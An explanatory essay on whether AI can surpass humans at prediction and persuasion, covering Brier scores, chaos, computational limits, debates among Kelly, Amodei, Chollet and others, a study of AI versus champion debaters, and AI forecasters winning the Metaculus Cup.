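Nobody can forecast a fair coin toss better than 50–50, and many events are partly like coin tosses. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability f and receives a penalty of (f − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This penalty is the Brier score, and lower is better. If the event's real chance is q, the average penalty is

q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

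Part of a forecast's expected Brier score, a measure of error, comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and only the rest depends on the forecaster. For an event with a 70 per cent chance, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 and a person who says 60 per cent averages 0.22, so a superhuman forecaster could hardly improve on that person's score.

However, q is the chance given everything a forecaster could find out in time. If someone reads a poll that everybody else missed and learns that the chance is really 95 per cent, the unavoidable part of the error falls to less than 0.05. An error that looks unavoidable may therefore exist only because people don't have time to read more.

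In chaotic systems, even far better information improves predictions very little. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown about 240 million times (5¹²), to more than two centimetres. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about four bounces.

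The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that limits on prediction also limit how intelligent anything can usefully be. Sotala replies in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) that the limits are real but people are probably not close to them. He draws on research showing that experts learn what to notice and what is likely to happen next through practice with good feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters get such feedback, while intelligence analysts often never find out whether they were right. How predictable something is also depends on who is predicting it. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology.

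Sotala's best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run. Tetlock had earlier found that experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-range political forecasts, and other psychologists concluded that the task was impossible. The tournament's questions covered shorter periods. On the scale above, its best amateurs, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, averaged 0.125 in the first year, compared with 0.185 for other participants and 0.25 for always answering 50 per cent. Most forecasters were therefore making avoidable errors. Sotala adds that people can usually keep only about three causes and six steps in mind when they imagine how events will unfold, while a machine might handle many more. But the tournament scores do not show how much room there is above the superforecasters, or whether anyone can forecast politics decades ahead.

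Speed can still help when prediction fails. A machine cannot predict a coin toss, but it can act as soon as the coin lands. Sotala notes that the consequences of a surprise, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, may be much easier to forecast than the surprise itself.

### When the search grows too fast

Some problems have a best answer that nobody can find in time. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats persuasion as choosing which facts to present so that a listener's belief in a claim passes some threshold. Checking whether a given selection works is quick, but n facts allow 2ⁿ selections. The paper proves that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. A computer that tried a billion selections a second would need about 37 years to try every selection of 60 facts. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only 70 facts.

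This makes perfection impractical, but machines can still outdo people. No computer can search chess to the end either, and programs still play it far better than anyone because people are even further from perfect play. A faster machine gains little when it has to check every possibility, but it can gain a lot when a good answer is enough and people's answers are not yet very good.

### When the work has to wait

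Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, he argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading every existing paper and thinking hard, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider. Kelly thinks simulations can help find promising ideas but cannot replace experiments, because a simulation runs faster than reality only by leaving something out.

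AlphaFold often predicts in minutes a protein structure that would take a laboratory months to determine, even though it skips nearly all of the physical process by which the protein folds. But it learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades, so Kelly is right that someone had to do the experiments.

Dario Amodei accepts much of this argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he proposes thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence". Economists ask how much more a business would produce with slightly more labour and everything else unchanged, and Amodei asks the same about intelligence. An air force with no spare planes gains little from more pilots, and extra intelligence likewise achieves little when something else it needs is scarce. The possible limits he lists include the speed of the physical world, a lack of data,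 systems too complex or chaotic to predict, what people and laws allow, and the laws of physics.

Intelligence can be very valuable even when it cannot speed up testing. Suppose a new drug takes three years of thought and nine years of experiments and trials. A machine that thought instantly would only cut the total from 12 years to nine. But if better choices raised the share of drugs that pass their trials from one in ten to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs.

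Amodei expects AI to achieve a lot in biology, partly because some past discoveries were delayed until someone had the right idea. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a tool for editing genes. He predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. Those figures are guesses by the head of a company that sells AI. Kelly also expects AI to speed up discovery significantly, so the two disagree mainly about how much.

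Waiting for other people is harder to avoid when the purpose of the work is to get their agreement. A machine can draft a treaty in a minute, but governments still have to ratify it.

### Does more intelligence mean more power?

Kelly also doubts that "smarter than humans" means anything, because intelligence is many abilities, not a single quantity. A squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus on one scale. He adds that no mind will be best at everything, because designing one involves trade-offs.

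Machines could outdo people even if all of this is true. A machine can be superhuman at a particular task without there being a general scale of intelligence. AI Impacts' prediction is about a set of systems, so it could come true without any one machine being best at everything. Kelly himself observes that no single machine can do everything a person does, but machines as a class beat people at physical feats, which was enough to transform physical work.

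François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence cannot be separated from its environment. A mind works with a particular body, culture and set of problems, and most of what people can do depends on tools and knowledge outside their heads. Most people with the highest IQs lead fairly ordinary lives, and he took this as evidence that brainpower alone does not decide what people achieve.

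Sotala's paper includes some evidence against this, from a 50-year study of more than 5,000 gifted young people. About 1 per cent of the general population has earned a patent. In the study, 3.8 per cent of the bottom quarter of the top 1 per cent by ability had earned one, compared with 7.5 per cent of the top quarter and 19 per cent of a group selected as one in 10,000. Ability therefore seems to matter even at the top, although gifted children may also get better schools and contacts. Chollet still has a point, since four-fifths of even the most gifted group had no patent. But developers can give a machine a very rich environment, with most of what people have published and many software tools.

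The computer scientist Ernest Davis questions whether greater intelligence brings power. Bostrom argued that a fairly small change in the brain gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis answers that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect, in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to people with a person's relation to a mouse. Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant has a far larger brain but does not rule over mice.

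Commenters on the post suggested that humans became powerful through culture, by storing knowledge and passing it on. One thought that people 20,000 years ago had abilities closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern person with the internet. Another replied that early humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. If culture is the main explanation, Davis is right that a better brain brings little power by itself. But this gives people little reassurance about competing with machines, because storing and copying knowledge are among machines' clearest advantages.

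In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) likewise attribute human power to tools rather than raw intelligence. People today have much the same brains as people tens of thousands of years ago but can do vastly more. They see AI as another such tool, so they would compare AI with people who have good tools of their own. Narayanan also said in a podcast interview, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), that an AI's power depends partly on its environment, which people control.

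People can refuse to give a system access to money or machinery, but they can reverse that choice, and it doesn't limit what the system could do with access. The argument about tools works well as long as the person adds something to what the tool does. When an AI produces work much faster than its user can read it, the user has to slow it down or accept work without checking it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also thought people were already near the limit at forecasting geopolitical events and at persuading people to act against their own interest. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software tools, at either task, because they thought most of the remaining error in such tasks was unavoidable. A reader of their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, suggested that another reason is that people work out what is getting in the way of their goals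 and adapt.

One reply, from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, was paraphrased by a reader as saying that every field has geniuses who seem to mark the limit of human potential until somebody better comes along. That is a good reason to doubt claimed ceilings, but it cannot show that any particular one is false. There are now direct tests for persuasion and forecasting.

### AI against champion debaters

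*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants were randomly assigned a human or an AI persuader and were not told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

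The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people, along with 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
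|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. In a direct comparison with their earlier selves, they improved by about one point, a difference that could easily be chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the AI's average.

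The AI normally replied in under a second with 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. In the most informative test, the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Under those limits it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 normally. Across all the groups, persuasiveness closely tracked the number of claims, and true claims were no more persuasive than false ones.

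In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21.3p compared with the control conversation. The human persuaders, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased it by 6.6p.

The experiments gave the people and the AI the same issues and text format, and similar listeners. But unlike real campaigners, the people could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may have slowed people down, and that they might persuade better face to face or with listeners who already trust them.

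These results are strong evidence that even very skilled people are not near the limit of persuasion by text. They do not strictly refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because changing one's mind about a policy or giving away part of a £1 bonus is not clearly against one's interest. Also, no one tested a team of debaters who could paste from prepared notes, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor meant by teams with simple tools. Such a team might close part of the gap, since the AI's lead vanished at human typing speed.

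The effects also faded. In follow-ups 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

Outside a paid study, it is also hard to get people to spend 14 minutes talking to a persuader. Narayanan and Kapoor observed in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology in September 2025 that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened. This is compatible with the experiments if campaigns struggle more to get voters' attention than to find good arguments.

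### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus is a website where people and AI systems forecast world events. Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professional forecasters were still better than AI models, and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

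The entrants answered the same questions but did not have to put in equal effort. The people competed for shares of a $5,000 prize, while start-ups had built systems that could do far more research than any person. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of those start-ups, Preseen, calls such results "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. Top human forecasters also use AI for research, so the AIs were not competing only against unaided people. Three AIs in the top five are stronger evidence than one, but not three times as strong, because similar models share many errors.

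In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published an analysis which found that AI systems had matched superforecasters on a changing set of questions. They had not outperformed them, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting holds for now. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to their essay, described their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified", and for forecasting the second description looks more accurate.

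Some of the AIs' success came from reading what people had no time to read. Telling the Future reports that Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. It also reports that an AI can do a week of human research in half an hour. Such research reduces the part of the error in the Brier formula that had looked unavoidable.

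Developers can also give a system only the information available before some past event, see what it forecasts, and try again with different instructions. This provides the fast feedback that Sotala considers necessary for expertise, as long as the system has no access to later information.

The AIs have also made money. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But one big winner among many traders could be lucky, and a trader can profit by reacting quickly to news without being better at predicting it.

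AI forecasters have a weaker record on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on these in a test about a year earlier, and that experts thought it was still behind the top superforecasters. People making a decision need answers to such questions to know what would follow from each choice.

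AI makes forecasts much cheaper, even if it doesn't make them better. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked an AI system how likely it was that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered 7 per cent after five minutes. He says a team of superforecasters would take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. Nobody can yet tell how good this forecast is, but people could afford to ask for forecasts far more often.

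### Does the brain or the world set the limit?

You can test whether a task has room above the best human by imagining that the best person at it could fit a thousand years of thinking in before the same deadline, with a perfect memory and as many copies of themselves as they want. They get no new data, materials or permissions. If their work would be much better, their brain is the limit, and a machine has room to be superhuman. If it would be about the same, something outside their brain is the limit, and a machine can gain only by being faster or cheaper.

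A machine's cognitive advantages would greatly improve a chess champion's play, but not that of someone playing noughts and crosses or roulette. Many jobs include both kinds of task, so it helps to consider each part separately. A drug developer with these advantages would choose better drugs to test, but would still have to wait for patients to respond.

It is easy to guess wrong about where humans are near the limit. Slowing an AI down suggested that, at least in text conversations, much of the limit on human persuasion is how quickly a person can recall facts and type them. Narayanan and Kapoor had thought that the world set the limit. Where possible, it is better to test such guesses with a similar experiment that restricts the machine to a person's speed, memory or number of attempts and measures how much of its lead remains.
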